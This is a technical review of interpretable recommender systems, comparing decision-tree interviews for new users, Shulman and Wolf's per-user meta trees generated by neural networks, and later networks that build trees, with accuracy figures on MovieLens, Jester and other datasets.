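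Splitting the other answers more finely does not help these users. Karimi and colleagues gave each node six branches, one for each star rating and one for "unknown", and Pozo and colleagues report that this improved on Golbandi's tree. But the extra branches divide only the people who know the film, so the "unknown" branch for a given film stays the same size. The tree also becomes harder to print, because six levels of three-way splits produce at most 729 leaves, while six levels of six-way splits produce as many as 46,656.

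### Weighing several answers

Sun and colleagues proposed showing up to four films on a screen, so that more people recognise at least one. Their tree keeps three branches at each node, instead of the 3⁴ = 81 needed to give every combination of four answers its own branch. It chooses the branch by a weighted sum of the answers, counting a "like" as 1, a "dislike" as −1 and an "unknown" as 0. A positive total sends the user down one branch and a negative total down another. The middle branch is for people who know none of the films.

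The weights have to be sparse, so nearly all of the thousands of films get a weight of exactly zero. The algorithm starts from the best single question and adjusts the weights to reduce the prediction error, with a penalty proportional to the sum of their absolute values. A stronger penalty leaves fewer films with a nonzero weight. The algorithm finds solutions with one, two, three and four films and keeps the most accurate. While it learns the weights, it uses soft routing, which sends each user down all three branches with probabilities that depend on the total. The finished tree uses hard routing, which sends each user down only one branch.

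One node in the printed tree gives *Armageddon* a weight of 2.8, *Independence Day* 0.4 and *Being John Malkovich* −0.3. The answer about *Armageddon* decides the branch for everyone who knows the film, because the other two answers can change the score by at most 0.7. Someone who doesn't know *Armageddon* but likes the other two films scores 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and takes the same branch as people who like *Armageddon*.

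Another node gives *From Dusk Till Dawn* a weight of 2.3, *The African Queen* −2.0 and *Chinatown* −0.1. Someone who likes *From Dusk Till Dawn*, a violent vampire film, and knows neither of the others scores 2.3. Someone who dislikes *The African Queen* and knows neither of the others scores 2.0 and takes the same branch, though these two people may have little in common. The branch's description is "has a positive weighted total", which is less plain than a description from the single-question tree, such as "likes *Armageddon*". A reader needs a user's individual answers to know what it means for that user.

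Because people with different answers now reach the same leaf, one set of predictions per leaf is no longer enough. Sun and colleagues put a linear regression in each node, which turns all the user's answers so far into a latent vector. In their experiments, the vector has 15 factors, and after 20 questions the regression has 21 inputs, including a constant, which makes 315 coefficients. The model then multiplies the user's vector by each film's vector. Two people at the same leaf can therefore get different lists, and the route alone cannot explain either list.

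The article includes one interview in full. On the first screen, the user likes *Lost in Translation* and doesn't know *The Royal Tenenbaums*, *Independence Day* or *Being John Malkovich*. On the second screen, the user likes the comedies *How to Lose a Guy in 10 Days* and *Miss Congeniality*, dislikes *Pulp Fiction* and doesn't know *Taxi Driver*. The system recommends *Indiana Jones and the Last Crusade*, *The Sixth Sense*, *The Green Mile*, *Life Is Beautiful* and *Toy Story*.

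None of the five resembles the two comedies the user liked. All five are popular films that many people would enjoy, which fits the patent's warning that predictors built to minimise RMSE make safe recommendations. But nothing in the interview explains why *The Green Mile* was chosen over a hundred other popular films. Only other people's ratings connect the questions to the recommendations.

### Accuracy and time

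Sun and colleagues compared their trees with functional matrix factorization and with a set of four single-question trees, using MovieLens 1M, EachMovie and a sample of the Netflix data with 120,000 users and 8,000 films. Zhou and Zha, two of the inventors of functional matrix factorization, also worked on this study.

For the same number of screens, the trees with three or four films per screen were the most accurate, partly because they collect more answers per screen. For the same number of films, there was little difference at first, but the multiple-question trees did better in longer interviews. Single-question trees stopped improving after six or seven levels, when too few training users remained in each leaf, while multiple-question trees could use more answers before reaching that point. All the differences were small. On MovieLens, every method scored between 0.916 and 0.928 at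 every stage of the interview, and on the Netflix sample the scores ranged from about 0.91 to 0.93.

The number of questions is only a rough measure of what an interview costs the user, so the researchers also timed 76 people. Each person took an interview with one of eight trees, which differed in the number of films per screen and in the kind of answer. The average times per screen, in seconds, were:

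| Films per screen | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like, dislike or unknown | 4.4 | 6.7 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| 1 to 5 stars, or unknown | 6.9 | 9.6 | 10.1 | 13.9 |

Users took 2.4 times as long to answer a screen of four films as a screen of one, or about 2.6 seconds per film instead of 4.4. The tree with one film per screen was as accurate as the others in interviews of up to about 20 seconds, but the trees with several films per screen were more accurate in longer ones. Star ratings carry more information than simple answers but took longer to give. They were clearly better on EachMovie and helped on the Netflix sample mainly in longer interviews. On MovieLens, the best choice was four films per screen with simple answers.

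Sun and colleagues combined timings from these 76 people with accuracy figures from the old ratings to estimate how accurate the recommendations would be after a given number of seconds. They did not measure whether participants liked what the system recommended. Only about ten people used each of the eight trees. The instructions told participants to answer at first sight, so a newcomer at home might take longer.

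### A test with 50 people

In *Active learning algorithm for alleviating the user cold start problem* (2025), De Pessemier, Willems and Martens asked real users to judge the recommendations. Their tree has only two branches at each node, one for people who like the item and one for everyone else, so it also works on services that record only likes. The tree chooses the questions, and a separate recommender uses the answers to make predictions, so a reader of the tree learns nothing about how the system picks its recommendations.

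Fifty people took two interviews about cultural events in Flanders, in random order and without knowing which was which. The tree chose which events to ask about in one interview, while the system asked about the most popular events in the other. After each interview, a recommender called TEASER suggested six events, which the participants rated.

Participants liked 52% of the suggestions after the tree interview and 49% after the interview about popular events. With 300 suggestions in each condition, this is a difference of about nine, which was not statistically significant. Scores for how well the system had ordered the suggestions were also almost the same, at 0.796 and 0.793. In the questionnaire, the tree interview scored slightly higher on most points, but the popular events interview scored slightly higher on whether the system had given good suggestions. None of these differences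 was significant either.

The same researchers had first run offline tests on MovieLens 1M and on existing records of Flemish events from a dataset called Publiq. The table shows the share of recommended items that counted as successes:

| Test | Interview tree | Most popular items |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M, average of five recommenders | 0.492 | 0.322 |
| MovieLens 1M, TEASER | 0.477 | 0.340 |
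| Publiq, average of five recommenders | 0.068 | 0.079 |
| Publiq, TEASER | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| 50 people, Flemish events, TEASER | 0.52 | 0.49 |

De Pessemier and colleagues describe the outcome as a discrepancy between offline and live testing, but their figures suggest a narrower conclusion. The large offline gain came from films. The tree had shown no advantage offline for the events and recommender used in the live test, and it showed no clear advantage live either. Fifty people are too few to rule out a small benefit, but a gain as large as TEASER's on MovieLens would have meant about 40 more successful suggestions out of 300, which would probably have been visible.

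Tests on MovieLens overstate how well interview trees work. MovieLens users rated 166 films on average and at least 20 each, so a simulated new user can answer many of the questions, whereas the average Publiq user liked only 1.36 events. Simulated answers are also well informed, because the simulation uses answers only from people who rated the item. The 50 participants often had to judge an event from its description, and De Pessemier and colleagues suspect that such answers are less accurate. A simulated user also never quits partway through the interview.

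The scoring may also explain part of the tree's lead on MovieLens. The researchers removed each user's interview answers from the hidden ratings that the recommender had to find. An interview about the most popular films therefore removes the easiest films to recommend, while an interview about other films leaves them in.

Offline scores can be misleadingly low as well. TEASER's success rate was 2.7% on the Publiq records and about 50% with live participants. An offline test counts a recommended event as a failure when the user has no recorded like for it, even if they would have enjoyed it.

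### Genres, pairs and conversations

Later designs use different kinds of questions. *The FacT* (2019) uses questions about product features that are mentioned in reviews. Haque and Wang (2022), in *Rethinking Conversational Recommendations*, proposed decision trees for systems that question users over several turns of a conversation. Most such systems use deep reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error what to ask, needs a lot of training data and is hard to interpret.

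Gharahighehi, Nakano and colleagues (2025) tried two other kinds of question in *Pairwise and Attribute-Aware Decision Tree-Based Preference Elicitation for Cold-Start Recommendation*, using Yahoo music data in which users had rated both artists and genres from 0 to 100. One version of their tree can ask about genres as well as artists. This should help with the "unknown" problem, since people who have never heard of a jazz musician usually know whether they like jazz. The other version asks which of two items the user prefers, with a third branch for people who have no preference.

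The researchers kept 1,701 users who had each given at least 100 ratings and treated 90% of them as new users with one known artist rating each. They then simulated 20 rounds of questions. The tree that included genre questions gave lower errors in the early rounds, but the tree with only artist questions was better from round 13 onward. Genre questions quickly give a rough idea of someone's taste, but after a dozen questions the remaining uncertainty is about individual artists.

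Pairs also gave a lower error than single items. Considering every pair would take too long, so the algorithm lists the 20 best single-item questions at a node and pairs the top item with the most similar one on the list. The idea is that a user who knows one of the two items will probably be able to compare them.

Gharahighehi and colleagues conclude that people give more informative answers when they compare two items, but they simulated the comparisons from users' separate ratings, counting 50 or more as positive and anything lower as negative. If a user had rated one artist low and had not rated the other, they recorded a preference for the low-rated artist. The branch "prefers A to B" can therefore contain people who gave A 10 out of 100 and have never heard of B. In a real interview, these people might choose B or say they had no preference.

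The tree also changes during the interview. After each round, the algorithm regrows it using the new answers and starts again from the top, skipping items it has already asked about. Golbandi's tree could be printed in advance, and a reader could check what would have happened if the user had answered differently. Here, the reader would need a copy of the tree for each round, and even those copies would show only why the system asked each question, because a separate recommender makes the predictions, as in the Flemish test. That recommender uses a form of matrix factorization.

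## A tree for every user: how meta decision trees are built and how accurate they are

The interview trees for Flemish events and Yahoo music only choose the questions, and a separate recommender makes the predictions. At a conference on AI, ethics and society in February 2020, Shulman and Wolf presented a method in which the tree itself makes the predictions. It gives a personal tree to each user who has already rated some items.

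Two simpler designs did worse. A single tree for all users is too coarse to capture individual taste, and its RMSE on MovieLens 100K was 0.995. Separate trees, each grown from one user's own ratings, had a higher RMSE of 1.018, even though they should capture individual taste better.

The separate trees overfit because they fit chance patterns in a few ratings that don't reflect a user's lasting tastes. Suppose a user likes three films and dislikes three others for reasons unrelated to genre, and each of 18 genre labels has a one-half probability of applying to any film. Each label then has a 1 in 32 chance of perfectly separating the liked films from the disliked ones, and the chance that at least one does so is about 44%. An algorithm that tries every test would put that label at the top of the tree, although it would be useless for predicting whether the user will like the next film. Real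 genre labels are less evenly spread, but searching through many tests on few ratings carries the same risk.

Other users' ratings can reduce this risk. If splits by a film's average rating usually stay accurate on ratings the tree has not seen, and splits by genre often don't, a system trained on many users can learn to prefer splits by average rating when a user has rated few films.

### A small example

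Shulman and Wolf illustrate the idea with a user who has rated four films. The tree first tests whether a film's average rating is above 3.7. If it isn't, the prediction is 2.7 stars. If it is, the tree tests whether the film is an action film, and predicts 4.7 for action films and 3.2 for the rest. The four rated films reach these leaves:

| Film | Average rating | Genre | User's rating | Value at the leaf |
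|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dumbo* | 3.2 | fantasy | 2 | 2.7 |
| *Titanic* | 4.7 | drama | 3 | 3.2 |
| *Die Hard* | 4.8 | action | 4 | 4.7 |
| *300* | 4.2 | action | 5 | 4.7 |

The tree then predicts ratings for four films that the user has not rated. *Stolen* gets 2.7, so its average must be 3.7 or lower, and its genre makes no difference. *Batman* gets 4.7 because it is a well-rated action film. *Vice* and *Avatar* both get 3.2, so the example does not count *Avatar* as an action film, though many viewers would. Changing that label would raise its predicted rating from 3.2 to 4.7.

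A neural network sets the values at the leaves, so they are not the averages of the user's ratings. In this illustrative example, the leaf values are 2.7, 3.2 and 4.7, while an ordinary regression tree with the same tests would have 2, 3 and 4.5. Pulling the averages toward the user's overall mean of 3.5 would not explain the difference, because it would raise the first two values but lower the third.

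### Three networks that build the tree

Shulman and Wolf train three networks together on the ratings of many users. The first, $h$, turns each item a user has rated into a vector. Together, these vectors give a numerical summary of the user's ratings, called an embedding. The second, $f$, proposes the test at a node, and the third, $g$, sets the value at a leaf.

Both $f$ and $g$ receive the embedding of everything the user has rated and the embedding of the items that reach the current node. All rated items reach the top node. Network $f$ outputs a test that divides them into branches, and each branch gets its own embedding. Network $f$ then outputs the next test in each branch. At the end of each branch, $g$ outputs the predicted rating.

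Network $f$ produces a test directly from the embeddings, using what it learned from other users during training, whereas the ordinary method searches through all the possible tests. In the example, it might produce a test of the average rating partly because such tests worked for other people with similar ratings. Four ratings alone could not show that 3.7 is a better dividing line than 4.0, since both would separate *Dumbo* from the other three films.

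The networks can also build a tree for someone who joins after training, once that person has rated a few items. Matrix factorization would first have to fit a new vector for that user. Neither method can personalize recommendations for someone who has rated nothing.

### Soft tests for training, hard tests for reading

Neural networks learn by making small adjustments that reduce the error, and a yes-or-no test makes this difficult. If the threshold in the example moves from 3.70 to 3.71, probably no film changes branch, so no prediction changes and the training procedure can't tell whether the move helped. Shulman and Wolf therefore train with soft routing, as Sun and colleagues did for their interview trees. A soft test of this kind usually has the form

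$$p(x) = \sigma(w^\top x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the list of the film's features, $w$ gives a weight to each feature, and $b$ is a constant. The film goes down one branch with weight $p(x)$ and down the other with weight $1 - p(x)$. The prediction combines all the leaves:

$$\hat r(x) = \sum_{\ell} \pi_\ell(x)\, v_\ell$$

The value at leaf $\ell$ is $v_\ell$, and $\pi_\ell(x)$ is the product of the branch weights along the path to that leaf. A small change in any number now changes the prediction slightly, so the error can be used to train all three networks at once.

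Suppose the top test in the example has a weight of 5 on the average rating, zero on everything else, and a constant of −18.5. The two branches then get equal weight at an average of 3.7. An action film with an average of 3.8 gives the upper branch a weight of 0.62 and the lower one 0.38. If the genre test is decisive, the soft prediction is 0.62 × 4.7 + 0.38 × 2.7, or about 3.9 stars, while the hard tree predicts 4.7. For an action film with an average of 3.6, the soft prediction is about 3.5 and the hard one is 2.7. Far from the threshold, the two predictions are nearly equal. For *Die Hard*, which has an average of 4.8, the soft prediction is 4.69 and the hard one is 4.7.

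Another reason soft tests are hard to read is that $w$ can mix many features. The training loss therefore includes a penalty that encourages sparse tests, which put most of their weight on one feature. Sparsity is separate from tree size, since even a tree with few nodes can have tests that mix all the features.

To make the tree readable, Shulman and Wolf reduce each test to a single feature and send each film down only one branch. The penalty matters because this conversion discards any weight left on the other features. If the top test also gave comedies a weight of 0.1, the balance point for a comedy would be an average of 3.68 instead of 3.70, so dropping that weight would hardly matter. With a weight of 2, the balance point would be 3.3, and dropping the weight would send every comedy with an average between 3.3 and 3.7 down the wrong branch, judged by the test the networks had learned.

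### Other people's opinions in a personal tree

The film trees can test genre, release year, and two features that come from other people's ratings, the average rating and the number of ratings. For Jester, the features include counts taken from the text of each joke.

A test such as "average above 3.7" brings collaborative filtering into the readable part of the tree. Suppose an action film has an average of 3.75 and the example user's predicted rating for it is 4.7. If a few disappointed viewers pull the average down to 3.65, the prediction falls to 2.7, even though the user's tree and ratings haven't changed.

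The average rating is also a practical problem for new films, which have no average until somebody rates them. A system would have to substitute another number, which would decide the branch the film takes.

The average rating is the only visible sign of other people's ratings in the tree. Those ratings also influence the tree in a way that readers can't see, because they were used to train $f$ and $g$ and so helped determine which tests appear and what values are at the leaves.

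### Accuracy on films and jokes

Shulman and Wolf compared the meta trees with simpler trees and with less readable methods. For MovieLens 100K, they used a standard division of the data that hides a fifth of the ratings. The results include these:

| Method | RMSE on MovieLens 100K |
|---|---|
| Best competing method (GC-MC) | 0.905 |
| SVD++ | 0.932 |
| Meta trees, soft routing | 0.947 |
| Meta trees, hard routing | 0.970 |
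| One tree for everybody | 0.995 |
| A tree fitted to each user's ratings alone | 1.018 |

GC-MC treats the rating table as a network in which ratings link users to items, and learns vectors by passing information along the links. *Contrastive Matrix Completion with Denoising and Augmented Graph Views for Robust Recommendation* (2025) describes a line of successors to GC-MC, including IGMC. IGMC makes each prediction from the small part of the network around the user and the item, so it can handle pairs that were not in its training data.

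The hard meta trees have the lowest error of the three readable designs, 2.5% lower than the single tree and 4.7% lower than trees grown from each user's ratings alone. Personal trees are therefore more accurate than the single tree only when they are built by learning across users.

Shulman and Wolf call the accuracy comparable to that of SVD, a standard form of matrix factorization. This is fair for the soft trees, which come within 0.015 of SVD++, but the hard trees are 0.038 behind SVD++ and 0.065 behind GC-MC. These gaps are substantial, since Netflix's grand prize required a total improvement of about 0.095. Only the hard trees are fully readable, with one feature in each test and one path for each film. The switch from soft to hard trees accounts for 0.023 of their 0.038 gap with SVD++.

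Shulman and Wolf also used MovieLens 1M and Jester. On Jester, SVD has a lower mean absolute error than the meta trees. Jokes are a difficult case for readable features, because counting what appears in a joke is a poor way to tell whether it is funny. Even a much richer description, an embedding of each joke's text, had a correlation of only 0.21 with the joke's average rating in *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026), which used a version of Jester with 150 jokes and 11,067 raters. The average rating was also a worse guide to what individuals liked in Jester than in any of the study's other datasets, which included ratings of faces and artworks.

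Shulman and Wolf accept that explainability involves a trade-off, and that the trees are typically slightly less accurate than the best published results. Readability itself may not cause this gap, since the methods in the table also differ in many other ways.

### Newer scores

The best methods' progress since 2019 is hard to measure because newer studies often hide different ratings or calculate the error differently. *Matrix Completion with Graph Information* (2025) reports an RMSE of 0.868 on MovieLens 1M for a method that links similar users and similar films, compared with 0.881 for an older method of the same type. Those tests hid 30% of the ratings, while the comparison in the meta tree study hid 10%. The same method would normally score worse with fewer ratings to learn from, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

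*Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) computes an RMSE for each user and averages them, instead of pooling all the hidden ratings. The two methods can give quite different results. If one user has 100 hidden ratings and an RMSE of 0.8, and another has 10 and an RMSE of 1.2, the average over users is 1.0, but the pooled RMSE is 0.84 because the first user supplies most of the ratings.

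Relative results are easier to use. On five splits of MovieLens 100K, a model in *Noisy Matrix Completion under Informative Missingness* (2026) had an RMSE more than 0.02 lower than its competitors because it learned from which films people had rated as well as from the scores. That gain is about as large as the difference between soft and hard meta trees. Progress looks slower on MovieLens 1M. GLocal-K, a neural network from 2021, still has an RMSE 0.9% lower than the method introduced in *Incomplete Matrix Regression* (2026), although the new method runs 99 times faster.

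### How much depends on the leaf values

One of Shulman and Wolf's experiments shows how much the system's accuracy depends on its unreadable part. When they replaced the leaf values from $g$ with plain averages of the user's ratings, as in an ordinary regression tree, the RMSE of the hard trees on MovieLens 100K rose from 0.970 to 1.063. That is worse than both the trees grown from each user's ratings alone and a single tree for everybody.

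Plain averages are unreliable when a leaf holds few ratings. Suppose a person's ratings of similar films vary with a standard deviation of one star. Predicting their true mean for those films would give an RMSE of 1, while using the average of ten ratings would give about 1.05 and the average of two would give 1.22. On MovieLens 100K, the least active users have 20 ratings. Hiding a fifth of them leaves about 16, or an average of two per leaf in a tree with eight leaves.

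Network $g$ can do better because it was trained on how other users with similar records later rated similar films. It can give a single low rating little weight, as it seems to do with *Dumbo* in the example. The older interview trees handled the same problem with a formula that pulled a leaf's prediction toward its parent's. A reader could recalculate that result by hand from the ratings and the formula, which nobody can do with $g$.

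The number at a leaf of a meta tree is the output of a neural network, whereas in most trees it would be the user's average rating for films that fit the branch. A reader who sees "2.7" will naturally take it as that average, but the user may never have rated such a film above 2. The reader can still see the whole prediction procedure, because the system does predict 2.7, but can't see the evidence for that number.

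The experiment shows that the tests alone don't account for the trees' accuracy, but it doesn't measure how good the tests are. A test that works well with learned leaf values may work badly with averages, for example if it often leaves one branch with a single rated film. The poor result could therefore come partly from a mismatch between the tests and the averages.

### Foreseeing the predictions

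One objection to meta trees is that they move the opaque part of the system to an earlier stage, because three neural networks that nobody can read decide what the tree contains. Shulman and Wolf answer by looking at how much a given explanation covers.

Shulman and Wolf call a meta tree semi-global because one set of rules covers every prediction for one user, while other users have different rules. A global model applies the same rules to everybody, and a local explanation covers only a single prediction. The trees grown from each user's ratings alone are also semi-global in this sense. Shulman and Wolf argue that a user who has the tree can foresee every prediction the system will make.

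This is correct for hard trees. The user in the example can tell that no film with an average of 3.7 or less will ever get more than 2.7, even one that might appeal to someone who gave *300* five stars. The user could object to that rule before the system used it to hide any films. A local explanation of why the system rejected *Stolen* would not reveal that the same rule applies to everything else.

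The claim that users can foresee a tree's predictions is weaker for soft trees. Their predictions are just as fixed, but to work one out, a user has to calculate a weight for every leaf and add up the results. A tree with five levels of tests can have 32 leaves, so few people would call this foreseeing, even though a user could do it with a spreadsheet.

The user also can't rely on the old tree to predict what the system will do after they rate another film. The new rating changes the embedding of the user's ratings, which is an input to every test and every leaf value, so any part of the tree can change. The old tree doesn't show what the new one will contain. The user would have to run the networks again to find out whether a higher rating for *Dumbo* would have removed the rule about averages. A semi-global model therefore explains what the system will do with the user's current ratings,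 which is much more than LIME explains, but not how those ratings produced the rules.

### Later networks that generate trees

Other researchers have since trained neural networks to produce decision trees, mostly to classify rows in ordinary tables of data. *Learning a Decision Tree Algorithm with Transformers* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced MetaTree, a transformer, which is the type of network behind large language models. Despite its name, MetaTree is not a recommender. It takes a table of up to 256 rows and 10 features and picks one cell. That cell's column becomes the feature to test, and the cell's value becomes the threshold. The system then divides the rows by that test and runs the network again on each part.

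MetaTree learned to build decision trees by imitating those of two other algorithms. For each of 541 datasets, Zhuang and colleagues drew 10,000 samples and grew two trees on each sample, one with CART and one with GOSDT. CART, the standard method, chooses the best test at each step, while GOSDT searches for the best tree as a whole. This produced 10.82 million trees, all with two levels of tests. The network first learned to copy the GOSDT trees, then to copy whichever tree in each pair had done better on new data.

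With two-level trees, MetaTree was the most accurate of five methods on 72 of 91 datasets not used in its training. Its average rank was 1.34, compared with 2.68 for GOSDT and 3.30 for CART. Its splits tended to resemble CART's where CART generalised better, and GOSDT's where GOSDT's whole-tree search did better. MetaTree was also more accurate than the older single-tree methods with three and four levels. Its leaves are easier to interpret than those of Shulman and Wolf's trees because each holds the most common class among the training cases that reach it.

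Wang and Johansson (2026), in *MotherTree*, did not use example trees. Their network reads a table and produces a complete tree in one step. They trained it on artificial datasets by checking how well its trees predicted the labels, so, like Shulman and Wolf, they had to get learning signals through yes-or-no tests, but they used a different method. The tree makes hard decisions throughout, and the training procedure adjusts the network as if those decisions had been smooth. The network therefore never has to convert a soft tree into a hard one afterwards.

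Wang and Johansson tested single trees with up to five levels on two collections of datasets. The scores below are for tasks with two classes and at most 200 training cases. They give the probability that the tree ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and higher is better:

| Method | TabArena | OpenML-CC18 |
|---|---|---|
| MotherTree | 0.692 | 0.766 |
| CART | 0.670 | 0.759 |
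| Tree written by a language model | 0.641 | 0.669 |
| GradTree (same form of tree, trained from scratch) | 0.635 | 0.725 |
| MetaTree | 0.632 | 0.705 |

MetaTree performed well below CART here, the reverse of what Zhuang and colleagues found. The conditions were less favourable to MetaTree because it had been trained only on two-level trees, while this comparison allowed five levels. The language model in the table wrote its trees from descriptions of the data, such as column names, without learning from the rows.

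MotherTree's advantage is also limited to small samples. With 1,000 training cases, CART was ahead on both collections, by 0.731 to 0.722 and by 0.783 to 0.776. This is consistent with the meta trees, which also use experience from elsewhere to make up for a shortage of data. But on tasks with more than two classes, MotherTree was much weaker than CART even with 200 cases, scoring 0.698 to CART's 0.779 on TabArena. Predicting ratings from 1 to 5 stars would be such a task if a system treated each score as a class.

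By default, Wang and Johansson replace the leaf values from their network with the class proportions among the training cases at each leaf, so a reader can check every leaf against the data. Shulman and Wolf's trees lost much of their accuracy when plain averages replaced the learned values. The difference in sample size may explain why this step works for MotherTree. Its smallest test setting allowed up to 100 cases, while many MovieLens users have rated far fewer films.

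A network that generates all of a tree's tests at once may produce a path that no case can follow, such as "released after 1990" and then "released before 1980". Ordinary trees avoid this fault. Wang and Johansson counted such contradictions and found fewer in MotherTree's trees than in those that GradTree trained from scratch. They made each node depend on the nodes above it, which also improved accuracy. However, every tree has the same shape, so some nodes may be unnecessary.

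In *Learning Sparse Decision Trees via Transformer Variational Auto-Encoders*, Fidone, Cascione and Guidotti (2026) explicitly aimed for small trees. Their system, TREVIS, starts with many trees for a single dataset and trains a network to turn each tree into a short list of numbers and back again. It then adjusts the numbers step by step toward trees that should be both accurate and small, and turns the results back into trees. These trees were as accurate as those from methods that search for a nearly optimal tree, and they were simpler. TREVIS does not apply what it learns from one dataset to another, so it is less useful for a user with a handful of ratings.

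A user's rated films, with their genres, years and average ratings, form a small table of the kind that MetaTree and MotherTree take as input. But the three later studies tested their systems on general classification data, not on recommendation. MotherTree learned from artificial tables, in which no column means "average rating" or "action film". Shulman and Wolf's networks were trained on ratings from people who had rated the same films, described by the same features, so they could learn that testing the average rating is usually a safe choice.

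## What the per-user trees showed: average-followers, new users and contrarians

A hard meta tree is short enough to print, so Shulman and Wolf could look for patterns in individual users' trees. They found three types in each of their three datasets. Most users had trees that tested specific features, such as a film's genre. Some users, mainly those with few ratings, had trees that tested only an item's average rating. The third type also split items by average rating, but predicted higher ratings for items that other people liked less.

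Two of the printed trees belong to film viewers who generally agree with the average rating. Shulman and Wolf concluded that one viewer dislikes adventure films and that the other tends to trust a film's average rating when many people have rated it.

Unlike the first conclusion, which is about a person's taste, the second may only reflect how averages behave. An average of a few ratings is unreliable for every user, and the trees test the plain average, without the formula that pulls a film's bias toward zero. A test on the number of ratings can partly make up for the missing formula, so it might improve predictions for almost any user. Shulman and Wolf don't report how many other users' trees contain the same test, so a reader can't tell whether this user is unusual.

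### Trees that test only the average rating

Shulman and Wolf call the trees that split only on the average rating "classic CF trees", because they behave much like the baseline prediction in collaborative filtering. Their example is the tree of a Jester user who gives very high ratings. It sorts the jokes by average rating and adjusts its leaf values to match this user's ratings.

Such a tree approximates the baseline's straight line in steps, so it predicts the same rating for all films whose averages fall within one step. Suppose a user rates films 0.4 stars above average. The baseline predicts 4.0 for a film with an average of 3.6 and 4.4 for a film with an average of 4.0. A tree with one leaf for all averages between 3.5 and 4.1 might predict 4.2 for both.

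The tree is also more flexible than the linear baseline, in which one extra star in a film's average always adds one star to the prediction. A tree's leaf values can be closer together for a user who only partly shares the general opinion, or all the same for a user whose ratings are unrelated to it.

On MovieLens 100K, trees that used only the average rating were more common among users with few ratings. Shulman and Wolf explain that the system can't predict these users' preferences with much certainty, so an adjusted version of the consensus is a reasonable choice.

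Some arithmetic supports them. Suppose a new user has rated two adventure films, both one star lower than the baseline predicted. Suppose also that a user's ratings vary around their true level with a standard deviation of one star, and that true differences between users in their liking for adventure films have a standard deviation of 0.3 stars. The best estimate of this user's attitude to adventure films is then

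$$\frac{2 \times (-1)}{2 + 1/0.3^2} \approx -0.15 \text{ stars}$$

With 30 such films instead of two, the estimate would be −0.73. A branch for adventure films would hardly change the first user's predictions and would use up one of the few tests in the tree. The average rating is useful from the start because it summarises many people's opinions of the film.

Older experiments show how much the consensus can contribute to accurate predictions. Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl (2002), in *An Empirical Analysis of Design Choices in Neighborhood-Based Collaborative Filtering Algorithms*, used 100,000 MovieLens ratings by 943 users and hid ten of each test user's ratings. Predicting each film's average rating gave a mean absolute error of 0.835 stars. They then took the user's own average and adjusted it by how far, on average, the film's raters had scored it above or below their own averages, which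 reduced the error to 0.784. A personalized method that consulted up to 60 similar users reached 0.747. Adjusting the consensus to the user's general level therefore gave nearly 60% of the personalized method's improvement over the film average, without any information about which films the user liked.

Shulman and Wolf also compared the meta trees with SVD++ for users with different numbers of ratings, and the two methods performed similarly in every group. They don't specify whether these were soft or hard trees, which matters because only the soft trees came close to SVD++ overall. Similar results for users with few ratings are to be expected, since SVD++ also falls back on the consensus, though a reader can see this happen only in the tree.

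A reader can still misjudge a tree that tests only the average rating, because someone with 15 ratings and someone with 300 might both have one. For the person with 300, the tree is fairly good evidence of mainstream taste, because the system had plenty of data in which to find a more useful test. For the person with 15, it may mean only that the system has too little data about them. The reader therefore needs to know how many ratings the tree came from.

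### Reverse trees

Shulman and Wolf did not expect the third type, which they named "reverse trees". The printed example, a Jester user's tree, divides the jokes much as a classic tree does, but its leaf values run in the opposite order, so the jokes with the lowest averages get the highest predictions. A user whose ratings run opposite to the items' averages is a contrarian.

Ordinary collaborative filters have trouble predicting contrarians' ratings because the baseline adds the same item bias for every user. Matrix factorization can correct this through its latent factors, but they have to cancel the bias before they can reverse it.

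Suppose the overall mean is 3.5 and a contrarian with no user bias rates films exactly the wrong way round. Film A has an average of 4.5 and film B has an average of 2.5. Suppose also that one latent factor is 1 for films like A and −1 for films like B. To match the contrarian's ratings, the user's number on that factor has to be −2, half of it to cancel the item bias and half to reverse it. If the penalty on large values has the same effect as ten extra ratings that agree with the baseline, the number learned from $n$ ratings is $-2n/(n+10)$:

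| | Film A | Film B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Contrarian's rating | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Baseline prediction | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Matrix factorization, 10 ratings | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Matrix factorization, 40 ratings | 2.9 | 4.1 |

It takes the model ten ratings to predict the same score for both films. After 40, it ranks them in the right order but is still 0.4 stars out on each. The actual size of the error depends on the settings and on whether the model has learned a suitable factor, but its direction is the same.

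A tree can represent a contrarian user with a single test. If the average rating is above 3.5, the tree predicts 2.5, and otherwise it predicts 4.5. The network that sets the leaf values still has to predict from a few ratings whether the reversal will continue, but it can use what it learned from other users with similar records.

The training procedure gives some reason to think the reversals are more than chance. Shulman and Wolf built each training tree from one part of a user's ratings and measured its error on another part. Reversed leaf values would have increased that error unless, for at least some users, the ratings in the second part were also reversed. Some reverse trees may still be wrong, because the network can make errors for individual users.

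### From an odd tree to a test

The reverse trees suggested a hypothesis that Shulman and Wolf could test. If some people rate against the consensus, a model with an ordinary item bias should predict their ratings badly. For each MovieLens 100K user, they calculated the correlation between the user's ratings and the films' average ratings. It is positive for a user who tends to agree with other people and negative for one who tends to disagree. The meta trees were more accurate than SVD++ for users with negative correlations, and SVD++ became more accurate as the correlation rose.

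The second part of this result is weak evidence by itself. A user with a correlation near zero is hard to predict with any method that relies on averages, so errors should fall as the correlation rises from zero. Comparing the two methods on the same users is more informative, particularly because SVD++ was more accurate overall.

The overall RMSE would probably not reveal such a weakness. Suppose contrarians supply 2% of the hidden ratings, and SVD++ has an RMSE of 1.3 on them and 0.92 on everyone else. Its overall RMSE is 0.929. If a new method reduced the contrarians' RMSE to 1.2 and changed nothing else, the overall figure would fall only to 0.926. For this reason, some researchers evaluate recommenders on separate groups of users. *Understand your Users, An Ensemble Learning Framework for Natural Noise Filtering* (Hawat, Al Jurdi and colleagues, 2025) uses such a method and points out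 that a pattern within a group can disappear or reverse when the groups are combined.

Anyone with the ratings and a copy of SVD++ could have grouped its errors this way without a tree, but there are many ways to group users, and reading the reverse trees gave a reason to try this one. Readers of a medical model similarly noticed a strange rule about asthma. In both cases, reading the model led people to a question they would not have reached from its accuracy score.

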